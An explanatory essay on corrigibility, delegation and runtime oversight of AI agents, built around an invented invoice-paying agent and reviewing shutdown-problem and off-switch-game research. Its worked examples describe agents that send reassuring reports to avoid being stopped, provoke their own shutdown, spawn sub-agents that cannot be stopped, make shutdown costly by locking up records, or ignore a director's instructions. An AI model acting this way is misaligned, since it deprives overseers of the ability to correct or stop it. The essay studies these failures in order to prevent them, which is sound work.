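# Corrigibility, safe delegation and runtime oversight of AI agents

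## Agents that act over time and the three goals set for them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Companies now give agents access to mailboxes, code and payment accounts, and let them run for long stretches without a person approving every action. People who build and govern these systems set three goals for them. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without working against them. Safe delegation means handing over a task with limited, traceable and revocable authority, and with someone answerable for the result. Runtime oversight, also called behavioural oversight, means observing and judging an agent's behaviour while it runs, and being able to intervene.

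*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for governing agents while they run, lists all three goals among those that runtime infrastructure should support. The researchers work at the bank Barclays and at Columbia University, and write in their own name. Their introduction doesn't define the goals, which are easy to mistake for a single goal because an agent meets all three when all goes well and the differences show when something goes wrong.

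### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts and carries out its actions. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as a request to open the newest message in a mailbox or write an amount into a row of a ledger. The harness runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next tool call. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or the run hits a limit on time or text. The nonprofit evaluator METR calls this software a "scaffold" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

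A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and results in one run. An agent can use a tool call to start another agent, called a sub-agent, and write its instructions. The sub-agent has its own loop and trajectory, and often returns only a summary of its work to the first agent. All of these actions pass through a harness, so the harness is the obvious place to record, delay or refuse them, provided the agent has no other way to reach the outside world.

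In the invented example used throughout, a firm has an agent pay its supplier invoices for a week. For each invoice, the agent takes five steps: it reads the mail, looks up the matching purchase order, makes an entry in the ledger, transfers the money and files the confirmation. 200 invoices therefore take 1,000 steps. When a batch needs separate treatment, such as invoices in a foreign language, the agent starts a sub-agent to handle it.

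*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work, provides terms for the parties involved with this agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the firm. The delegator is whoever assigns a task. On Monday morning that is the accounts manager, but when the agent hands a batch to a sub-agent, the agent is the delegator of that batch and the firm remains the principal. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, and may be a software vendor the accounts manager has never met.

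### Why duration matters

Suppose the invoice agent gets 99.9% of its steps right. If errors are independent, the chance that it completes all 1,000 steps in a week without a mistake is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. This chance depends on the error rate multiplied by the number of steps, so the chance of completing two weeks of the same work without a mistake is only about 14%. For a 90% chance of a week without mistakes, the agent's error rate could be no higher than one in roughly 9,500 steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) makes a consistent observation, that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

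The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but probably wrong. An agent that misunderstands one supplier's discount terms will make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier. If an agent makes no errors in nine weeks out of ten and errs on 1% of steps in the tenth, its average error rate is still one in a thousand, but the bad week contains about ten mistakes. Test results point to this sort of clustering, at least between tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 37% therefore illustrates how fast small error rates add up, but it isn't a forecast for any real agent. It also doesn't account for errors the agent corrects. An agent may notice a wrong ledger entry and fix it, though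 a transfer to the wrong account can be much harder to undo.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The hours indicate how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. The 46% is an average over kinds of work with very different success rates, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

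A success rate near one half is of little use to a firm that wants its invoices paid, and agents can reach higher rates only on much shorter tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a second-hand table of METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at 50% success on tasks that take humans about 12 hours and 80% on tasks that take them about 70 minutes. That is a drop to about a tenth, where constant, independent errors would predict a drop to about a third (if the number of steps grows in line with the human hours), though the uncertainty around both times is large. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's internal data that 80% success corresponds to tasks of only about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in the agents' favour. His figure depends on that adjustment, but it is hard to dispute that task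 length falls as the required success rate rises. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

Duration also creates a problem that better accuracy would not remove, because steps within the rules can add up to a result that nobody would permit. Suppose the invoice agent may transfer up to €10,000 without a signature. It could then pay a €45,000 invoice in five instalments of €9,000. Or suppose a message on Monday gives new bank details for a supplier, and the agent, which has permission to edit the ledger, updates them. On Wednesday it correctly pays the supplier's invoice into the account listed in the ledger. If the message was a fraud, the money is gone, and a reviewer who looked only at Wednesday's transfer would find nothing wrong.

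Wang and colleagues give a case from finance with the same structure. An agent does market research, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade. Each step may look compliant, but the firm's dual-control policy requires independent approval between the analysis and the execution, and no one gave it. They also describe a trading agent with clearance for small retail trades that moves up to transactions worth millions while staying within its original permissions. The fault there is that the permissions were written for one purpose and stayed in force when the purpose changed. Ferreira calls such a system "locally correct" because each act passes, even though the behaviour as a whole drifts outside what anyone authorised. To catch this, a reviewer has to look at the whole trajectory, or at least a long part of it.

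### Three goals that come apart

Corrigibility is a property of the agent. It concerns what the agent would do if someone tried to correct it, so a week in which nobody tries reveals little about it. Its formal conditions are demanding and harder to state than the everyday idea suggests. Safe delegation is a property of the arrangement around the agent. An auditor could check much of it before the agent starts, including how much the agent may spend, when its access expires, who answers for the result, and whether its actions will leave a record that leads back to the person who authorised them. Runtime oversight is something other people or programs do while the agent works, and it lasts only as long as they keep doing it.

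The invoice agent can meet any of these goals and miss another. Suppose it is thoroughly corrigible and would stop if anyone in accounts told it to, but the firm has given it the master login to the main bank account, with no spending limit. The agent drops a decimal point and sends a supplier €480,000 for a bill of €4,800.00. It would have accepted a correction, but no one offered one in time, and the firm had given it far too much authority.

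Suppose the firm now delegates carefully. The agent has a limit for each transfer and another for the week, its access expires on Friday evening, and the finance director is accountable for the outcome. On Wednesday she tells it to stop paying a supplier whose deliveries are in dispute. The agent has the contract on file, classifies the invoices as valid and keeps paying them, a few thousand euros at a time. The limits cap the loss, and the director can still withdraw the agent's access to the bank. But she cannot correct the agent by giving it a new instruction, as she could if it were corrigible.

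Careful limits and a compliant agent are not enough if nobody monitors the agent's actions. Suppose a supplier sends each invoice twice, by mail and through a web portal, and the agent pays both copies all week. Every transfer is within the limits, and the agent would stop if the accounts manager told it to, but she does not open the records until the following Monday. Conversely, a clerk who watches every transfer live and can hold it might bring the firm through the week without loss, even if the agent has excessive authority and ignores instructions, provided the hold works without the agent's cooperation.

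That last condition separates two meanings of "stop." Ferreira distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for the principal, from shutting it down, which ends its operation, and notes that different parties can hold these two powers. The firm can cancel the invoice agent's right to pay while the vendor's servers keep it running. If the bank enforces the cancellation, the payments stop whatever the agent is disposed to do. An agent that keeps attempting transfers after that cannot harm the bank account, but it is not corrigible. Stopping an agent is therefore good evidence that the controls around it work, but fairly poor evidence that the agent is corrigible. Wang and colleagues include the ability to pause or contain the agent among the assumptions of their framework, so they in effect take those controls as given.

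### Oversight and control

"Oversight" is the least precise of these terms, and writers on AI policy often use it interchangeably with "control". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to distinguish the two. They draw on research about company boards, in which control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching over what others do. In their scheme, control is operational, acts beforehand or in real time, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or takes place after the event, and it usually aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. They use "supervision" for both.

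For the invoice agent, the €10,000 limit in the payment software is a form of control, and so is the software's requirement that a clerk approve large transfers before they go out. The auditor who reviews the ledger at the end of the month exercises oversight. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes catch as it happens and sometimes discover afterwards, but early enough to reverse the transaction. Discovery afterwards is enough when reversal is easy and reliable. Otherwise control is necessary, which is why they insist that every preventive form of oversight depends on some control. For example, an alert can help prevent a suspicious transfer only if a person or program can hold the transfer.

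The line between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which people monitor a system live and intervene, and this fits poorly with a definition of oversight as governance or review after the fact. They explain this partly by arguing that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, one can describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end as a machine under outside oversight, or as a single system of machine and inspector that contains its own control. One can describe the accounts department and the invoice agent in the same two ways. Manheim and Homewood deny that the choice is only verbal, since it can affect how people manage the system in practice.

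Runtime oversight can involve both oversight and control. A monitor is a program or model that reads a trajectory and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule or looks wrong. It performs oversight when it puts a payment on a list for Friday's review, and control when it blocks the payment. Blocking is more demanding because control, according to Manheim and Homewood, needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. The firm can easily set a spending limit, but it would find it much harder to list in advance every sequence of individually acceptable payments that it would regret.

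## What corrigibility requires across many steps

Some corrections work only if the agent cooperates, such as an instruction to drop one supplier or to wind up work it has already divided among sub-agents. But a system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to resist correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigible" and asked how to build an agent that has no such reason. They were thinking of future systems more capable than people, and they studied a shutdown button as a small model of correction in general.

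### Five conditions on the agent's goal

Their informal definition is broad. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems. The mathematical version is narrower and concerns the agent's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a score. The agent picks whichever action has the highest expected score. $U_N$ is the score for normal work, here for invoices correctly paid. Soares and colleagues set five conditions for the whole utility function $U$:

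1. $U$ must give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button. If the finance director orders a stop at noon on Wednesday, the invoice agent stops, even halfway through a batch.
2. $U$ must give it no reason to prevent the press. The agent has nothing to gain from leaving her message unread, or from sending her a rosy report so that she sees no cause to intervene.
3. $U$ must give it no reason to cause the press. An agent with a hard week ahead has nothing to gain from making an absurd payment to get itself stopped.
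4. $U$ must give it reason to create sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too. The sub-agent with the foreign-language invoices also stops on Wednesday.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$. It pays the invoices.

Without the fifth condition, an agent that never did anything would pass. A long run makes the second and fourth conditions difficult to meet, because something the agent did on Monday, such as starting a sub-agent that cannot receive messages, can make a stop fail on Wednesday. A test of the stop button on Wednesday morning might show that the main agent halts but miss the sub-agent.

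Even the first condition poses a problem, because someone has to define "shut down". Soares and colleagues mention an agent in the middle of constructing a building. If it immediately stops controlling the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles what it has built, part of it must stay active for hours or days. The invoice agent has a milder version of this problem. If it stops after making a transfer but before filing the confirmation, whoever takes over may pay the same invoice again.

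*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third condition, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. It also replaces the button with any request to shut down, and requires the agent to comply only in specified circumstances, because different situations may call for different behaviour.

### Why a maximiser resists, and what indifference repairs

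An agent can resist shutdown without fearing it. Suppose the invoice agent scores one point per invoice paid and nothing for being idle. On Wednesday it has 120 invoices left, and there is a 10% chance that the director stops it before it pays any more. If it carries on, it expects 108 points. If it first gives up the time needed for two invoices to write a reassuring report that removes any chance of a stop, it expects 118, so it writes the report. An agent that maximises $U$ likewise has reason to resist a change of goal, because it gives a low score to a future in which it maximises something else, even if it knows that its programmers intended the other goal.

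An obvious fix is to award points for stopping, but the size of the award matters. If the award is 150 points, the agent expects 123 if it carries on and close to 150 if it can provoke a stop while losing few points, so it has a reason to misbehave in front of the director. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent has reason to give up some points to prevent the press if the award is too low, and to cause it if the award is too high. In the invoice example, an award of 120 removes both incentives, but only at that moment, because the right figure changes with every invoice paid and every piece of news.

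They think penalties for deception or for blocking the button work less well. An agent that can gain from misleading its programmers will search for ways to influence them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The search may well fail, but they think a system that runs it at all is badly designed. They compare adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

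Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the four researchers, keeps the award at the right level automatically. Let $a_1$ be what the agent does before it learns whether someone has pressed the button, and let $U_S$ be a score for proper shutdown behaviour. Then

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{without a press} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{after a press} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

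The first part of $f$ adds the score the agent would have expected from uninterrupted work, and the second part subtracts the score it expects for shutting down. Whatever the agent does first, it then expects the same score on average whether or not the button is pressed. After a press, the agent acts on $U_S$ alone, because $f$ no longer depends on anything it can still choose. Before a press, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and believes that nobody will ever press the button. The first condition holds, and the fifth holds more or less. The agent also no longer has a reason to send the reassuring report, since doing so would lose it two invoices and gain it nothing.

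The same belief causes the trouble, because an agent that acts as if the button will never be pressed places no value on preparing for that. If the invoice agent needs one extra minute to give a sub-agent a working stop command, that minute slightly reduces $U_N$ and brings no benefit that the agent counts. A severe penalty in $U_S$ for runaway sub-agents doesn't help, because $f$ compensates the agent for it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't accept any loss of utility, however small, to keep its successors stoppable, and *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also identifies the fourth condition as the one their designs fail. This is a serious gap for the invoice agent, which routinely starts sub-agents.

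Soares and colleagues illustrate a second failure with an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average, but the agent can also build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. It would also have an incentive to remove any mechanism that shuts it down after good news. The technique therefore still violates the second and third conditions, though in less direct cases than those it was designed for.

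They suspected that reasoning about counterfactuals could fix the coin problem, and thought the sub-agent problem harder, though some later work has made progress on it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, review a variant called causal indifference, in which the agent evaluates its plans as if someone had set the instruction from outside, regardless of what the agent did. The agent then has reason to prepare for either instruction and to avoid sub-agents that won't stop, but still no reason to keep the human properly informed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of indifference that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has reached the point where someone may press the button, and finds that the agent can still gain by avoiding that point or turning itself into an agent without a button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes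 the stronger claim that its method can be applied to any goal and satisfies the first three conditions and the fifth, with an extension for sub-agents.

### Adding the human to the definition

All five conditions can hold and the outcome can still be terrible if the person with the shutdown button never presses it. Carey and Everitt therefore define a property of the agent and the human together, which they call shutdown instructability. Their example is a chatbot that aims to maximise conversation time. The definition has to exclude both steering the conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave and responding to a shutdown request by opening a new window.

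It has three parts. Obedience means the agent, including any sub-agents, is certain to shut down if the human requests it. Formally, $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$, where $H=0$ is the request, $S=0$ is the shutdown, and "do" means the request arrives regardless of what led to it. Vigilance means the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information available to them, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. The agent must behave in a way that ensures this, so it can't hide facts the human needs. Caution means shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero, where zero is the level the human regards as neutral.

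Caution prevents an obedient agent from making shutdown so harmful that no one should order it. Over several weeks, the invoice agent might move the supplier records into a format that only it can read. The finance director would then have lost control, despite being fully vigilant, because stopping the agent would bring the accounts department to a halt. She would be right to leave it running even if its payments were getting worse.

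The three parts guarantee that the expected value to the human is at least zero. When the human's information indicates that continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests a stop and an obedient agent complies. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the agent does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

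Carey and Everitt note that the guarantee still allows the agent to manipulate people about other matters, as long as the good it does outweighs the harm. For example, it might cure cancer and also talk someone into giving it more computing power. They analyse one shutdown decision and treat a long run as a series of such decisions, so the invoice firm would need someone vigilant at every step where a stop could matter. They concede that constant supervision may be impractical. An accounts manager who opens the records only on the following Monday is not vigilant during the week, so the guarantee lapses even if the agent is perfectly obedient. However, the definition concerns behaviour rather than motives, so people can test much of it without access to the agent's internals.

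### Nayebi's ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2025 proposal by the computer scientist Nayebi, published in a workshop volume in February 2026, claims to give the first complete formal solution to corrigibility by redesigning the agent's goal. Nayebi first proves that no single stream of reward can make an agent that maximises it satisfy all five conditions across all environments where the agent can shut down for zero reward, tamper with the source of its rewards, or reach disasters that happen to score well. The proposal therefore splits the goal into five utilities and ranks them.

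| Rank | Utility | How it scores a step | What it asks of the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off | Propose each transfer and wait |
| 2 | Switch access | Penalty for any change in the chance that the off-switch works, compared with doing nothing | Leave the director's access alone |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | Never report an unmatched invoice as matched |
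| 4 | Low impact | Penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals remains | Don't delete supplier records |
| 5 | Task | Ordinary value of the work, within fixed bounds | Pay the invoices |

The agent still adds everything up into one number, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights. With a task utility that runs from −1 to 1 and a smallest possible impact penalty of 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, in order of rank, meet Nayebi's requirements. If the agent acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 68 points on deference and can gain at most 67 elsewhere: 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 2 on the task. Obeying therefore scores at least one point higher, and this minimum difference is the first of three safety margins in the theorems.

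The argument works for a single decision, even with some inaccuracy. Nayebi bounds the chance of failure by the combined error in the learned utilities and in planning, multiplied by the sum of the inverse margins. With the weights above, that sum is about 11, so a combined error of a thousandth of a point keeps the chance of failure to at most about 1%. The drawback is that the best policy always waits for approval, which for the invoice agent means 1,000 requests a week.

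Nayebi then defines corrigibility over many rounds, with requirements that apply in every round before shutdown. If either party chooses "off", the run must end for good. The agent must never disable, hide or press the switch, and must never increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. Every sub-agent it starts must meet the same requirements in all later rounds. The agent pursues its task within these limits.

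The requirement for sub-agents also applies to any sub-agents they start. In Nayebi's design, the action that starts a sub-agent also copies the five utilities into it, so the foreign-language sub-agent would get the whole ranking along with its batch of invoices. Today's agents mostly give their sub-agents instructions in ordinary language, which is a much weaker form of inheritance. Nayebi also shows that if somebody later overwrites an agent's values, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever break the rules.

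The part about loss of control is new compared with the 2015 conditions and fits long runs particularly well. Nayebi represents it by a meter $L_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{t+1} = \min\{1,\; L_t + \eta(a_t) + \xi_t\}$$

Here $\eta(a_t)$ is the risk that the designer assigns to each action, and $\xi_t$ is random noise with mean zero. If the designer assigns 0.05 to any change in who receives the payment alerts, twenty such changes push the meter to its maximum, even though no single change looks like an attack on oversight. The agent gets no reward for a low reading, because the meter is used only in the proof.

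The meter and the definition are not fully consistent. Nayebi describes low-risk actions as leaving human control almost intact, but the definition forbids any action that raises the expected reading above that of doing nothing. If doing nothing carries no risk, even an action with a risk of 0.001 breaks the rule. The designer must either round small risks down to zero, which defeats the purpose of adding them up, or forbid much normal work.

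### What Theorem 3 establishes

Theorem 3 is meant to extend the guarantee from one decision to many. It bounds the chance that, at any point in $T$ rounds, the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes a high-impact step. The conditions in the published version are demanding, and the arithmetic below uses only those conditions.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the value the agent puts on a point in the next round relative to a point now. Nayebi requires each of the three safety margins to exceed

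$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,$$

where $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ are the weights and $B$ is the largest possible size of the task utility. The reason is that over many rounds a disobedient act may improve the agent's score later on. The margin in favour of obeying now has to outweigh everything the agent could possibly gain afterwards.

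The third margin is $\alpha_4$ times the smallest impact penalty (at most 1), minus $2B\alpha_5$, so it is always smaller than $\alpha_4$. Since the weights fall with rank, $B_{\max}$ is always larger than $4\alpha_4$. The condition therefore requires $1 > 8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which means a discount factor below 1/9. The limit appears to be slightly lower, at 1/11, because the first margin must exceed the same threshold. Near the limit, this requires $\alpha_1$ to be larger than $2\alpha_4$, which makes $B_{\max}$ larger than $5\alpha_4$.

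The proof gives a higher ceiling of one third, but it raises $\alpha_4$ while holding the three larger weights fixed, even though they must stay larger than $\alpha_4$. Its suggestion for higher discount factors is to clip rewards. Clipping the task reward can't help, because the four safety weights alone produce the limit, and shrinking all rewards equally shrinks the margins too.

An agent with a discount factor of 1/11 barely plans ahead. The transfer is the fourth of the five steps for each invoice, and from the first step the agent would value it at less than a thousandth of its worth. An agent this short-sighted already has little reason to resist shutdown, because the benefits of resisting come later. The designer could define a round as a whole day, but then the agent would ask for approval only once a day.

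A second problem with the bound on failures is that it multiplies the agent's error by the sum $1 + 1/\gamma + 1/\gamma^2 + \dots$, with one term for each round. At a discount factor of 0.1, just above the ceiling, ten rounds give a multiplier of about 1.1 billion, and smaller discount factors make it larger. The bound is then informative only if the error is less than about a billionth of $\alpha_4$. For the invoice agent's 1,000 steps, the multiplier has 1,000 digits. It grows this fast because mistakes in late rounds hardly affect the discounted total, so an agent can be very close to optimal overall and still behave badly at the end. The multiplier has no effect if the agent has no error, but nobody can learn five utilities from data without error.

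The other two guarantees in the theorem are also weak. If none of the listed failures occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ is at most $\exp(-\lambda^2/2T)$. For a level of 0.9, that limit is 96% over ten rounds and 99.96% over 1,000, so the bound permits a near-certain loss of control. The guarantee of net benefit seems to allow no error. It requires the agent's worst expected task utility to be at least $B$, but $B$ is also the maximum task utility, so the two must be equal and the permitted error is zero. Nayebi compares the agent with immediate shutdown, which would need an upper limit on the value of shutdown, but the assumptions set a lower limit instead.

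As it stands, the theorem provides no usable assurance for an agent that plans ahead and has learned its values. A better proof might give much better bounds, so this doesn't mean that an agent with ranked utilities would misbehave over many steps. Nayebi says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

The multi-step definition is more useful than the theorem. A tester can use it to check whether a stop reached every sub-agent, whether any action affected the means of stopping it, and whether the agent acted before it had approval. The definition also counts gradual erosion of control as a failure in its own right, which the 2015 conditions leave implicit. Separate scores also let a firm see that its agent has become less truthful even when its invoice count looks excellent.

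### Whom the agent should obey

A common objection is that a corrigible agent is only as good as the person who commands it. If the finance director is embezzling, an agent that accepts every correction from her is a better tool for embezzlement. This is right as far as the formal theory goes, since Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. Two small cases show this. In the first, acting is worth −2 to the human and shutting down is worth −1. The agent asks for approval, the human always says yes, and the result is −2 even though the agent did everything corrigibility requires. In the second, acting is worth slightly more than zero and shutting down is worth zero. An agent that disables its off-switch and acts is beneficial even though nobody can stop it.

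Carey and Everitt's guarantee doesn't resolve the objection either, because their theorem concerns value to the human who gives the instructions. A vigilant embezzler with an obedient, cautious agent gets a good result by her own standards, but the theorem doesn't cover the outcome for the firm.

Part of the objection rests on confusing accepting a stop with carrying out an order. An agent can refuse to pay the director's shell company and still shut down when she tells it to. Shutting it down lets her block honest payments but not get the fraudulent one made. The power to stop an agent is usually less dangerous than the power to direct it, though the building site shows an exception. The objection is much harder to answer when the bad principal can also modify the agent. The informal definition asks the agent to tolerate alteration, so she could remove its refusal to pay.

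If an agent decides for itself when its principal no longer deserves obedience, it may resist correction when its judgement is wrong, which is when correction matters most. An agent with a mistaken view of fraud, for example, could conclude in good faith that an honest director is a criminal. The circumstances in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* allow a compromise, because a developer could specify that the duty to shut down lapses if, say, someone has stolen access to the system. But each such exception, while protecting against a bad principal, also gives a mistaken agent another ground for resistance. It therefore seems better to deal with bad principals mainly outside the agent, by dividing powers. In the invoice firm, the director could stop payments, a second officer would have to approve new recipients, and only the vendor could alter the model.

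In the formal models, everyone knows who the human is, so developers have had to specify this in writing. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users, and gives them different degrees of trust. Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, and this takes priority over its wider ethical judgement when the two conflict. Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not use deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown to get its way. If someone has stolen the model, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it should still not resist shutdown.

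OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, sets a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules take precedence over the developer's instructions, and the developer's over the user's. It forbids the model from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of its own. Text from a tool or document has no authority by default, so if a supplier's email tells the invoice agent to ignore the finance director, the agent should treat it as information about the supplier rather than as an instruction. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but neither company has a theorem that guarantees this behaviour.

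## When an agent should ask before acting

If an agent waits for approval before every action, as in Nayebi's design, the accounts manager gets more requests than she can handle, but if it never asks, she discovers its mistakes only afterwards. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when asking is worthwhile, and whether an agent that aims to help its principal has a reason of its own to let someone stop it.

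### The value of asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets up the basic model. An agent can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent and the human share one score, which is the action's value to the human if the agent acts and zero if it is switched off. Only the human knows the action's value.

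Suppose the invoice agent is about to make an unusual payment that is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Paying at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the agent first asks a reviewer who always decides correctly, only the good payments go out, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The reviewer's decisions can't lower the agent's score, because the two share the same score and the reviewer blocks only payments that would reduce it.

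Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This goes further than the indifference technique that Soares and colleagues studied, because the agent gains from keeping its off switch. The gain depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If someone pressed it at random half the time, waiting would yield 1, and the agent would do better to pay at once.

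Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly blocks good payments and wrongly approves bad ones at the same rate $e$, asking yields

$$8(1-e) - 6e = 8 - 14e,$$

which drops below 2 once $e$ exceeds about 0.43. The agent should therefore put up with quite a poor reviewer, because a bad payment is both fairly likely and expensive. But suppose the agent thinks the probability of a bad payment is only 0.01. Paying at once then yields 9.6, and asking a reviewer who errs 10% of the time yields 8.88, so the agent pays without asking. At this level of confidence, asking pays only if the reviewer errs less than about 3% of the time. Even a perfect reviewer adds just 0.3 points, so the request isn't worth making if it costs the firm more than that in the reviewer's time.

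Deference that rests on uncertainty therefore fades as the agent becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a more forgiving model of error, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. They don't always regard this as a flaw, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident agent makes the same calculation as a rightly confident one, and also skips the review. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which an agent that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off.

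In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a model of how the agent forms its beliefs. The human compares options in pairs, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the agent fits a statistical model to her choices. She may choose wrongly when two options are nearly equal to her. They find that an agent facing such a human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Each answer that teaches the invoice agent what the firm wants therefore also gives it less reason to ask.

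### An agent with the wrong model of preferences

Unwarranted confidence can also come from a programming error, which *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's preferences from her behaviour. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the agent's reward function makes it score the −50 outcome as +54.

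An agent with this error prefers the risky action whatever the human wants. Its only use for her instructions is to learn what she wants, which doesn't affect its choice, so it ignores them, including an instruction to shut down. The error and the bad case occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the human can expect a loss whatever strategy she uses.

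Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown commands removes the expected loss in this game. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any agent that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But if a faulty agent can bypass the point where the button works, it does so, and the expected loss returns.

This is consistent with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's preferences are sound. The objection is that a shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, and a sound model of human preferences is one of those safeguards. If a sign error made the invoice agent score a bad payment as +30, it would expect 14 points from paying at once and would treat every refusal as the reviewer's mistake.

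### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an agent may act without asking even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares. In their main example, the agent has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the agent knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of -5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of -1.

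If the agent always asks, the human refuses on the old system, where running the code yields +3 or −5, and agrees on the new one, where it yields −1 or +5. The average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4.

It would be natural to give the human more information so that the agent defers to her more. A second example shows that this can backfire. There are now three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code:

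| System version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, it is best for the agent to ask about both types of code, which yields an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, it is best for the agent to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which yields 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always asking. Because the agent asks only about code B, she knows which type each request concerns, so she can block the one combination that loses 5 and allow everything else.

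Communication also has mixed effects. If the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But when communication is limited, allowing one more message can turn an agent that always asks into one that almost never does. Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game has only one round, that the human is rational and that both sides know the game's structure.

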